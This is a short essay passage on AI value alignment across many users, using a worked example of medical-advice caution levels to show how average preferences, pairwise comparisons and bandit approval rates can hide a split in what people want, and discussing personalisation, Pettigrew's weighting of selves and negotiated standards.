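When an assistant serves many people, their average preference can stay the same while nearly everyone's preferences change. Suppose it can give medical advice with low, medium or high caution, scored 1, 2 and 3. At first, everyone wants medium caution. Later, half want low caution and half want high:

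| | Average preference | Approval of low | Approval of medium | Approval of high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After | 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A developer who followed the average would keep medium caution, which is no longer anyone's first choice. Comparisons between low and high caution wouldn't reveal the split, because they could come out 50–50 both before and after it. A bandit learner given approval rates for each setting would switch to low or high once approval of medium caution fell. Its dynamic regret would then be zero, since no single setting pleases more than half of the users. But it would serve only one half, chosen arbitrarily. Medium caution may still be the fairest compromise if everyone ranks it second, but approval rates alone don't show this.

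Smart and colleagues report that researchers widely recognise the problem that current methods treat preferences as uniform across people and fixed over time. One response is to give each person the level of caution they want. That works when an answer affects only its reader, but advice about infectious disease also affects people who never asked for it. A company also cannot give each user their own rule on what the assistant may say about other people.

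Pettigrew's weights for one person's selves are hard to apply to different people. It may be reasonable for Aneri to give less weight to a future self with very different values. But a developer who gave users less weight the more their values differed from its own would be favouring people like itself.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 articles, defines alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups' values. One way to do this is to negotiate standards. People who disagree about how cautious medical advice should be might still agree that an assistant must state the main risks and say how certain it is. But as groups' values diverge, they may be able to agree on less. If negotiations fail, the existing standard normally stays in force, which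 favours whichever group it already suited.
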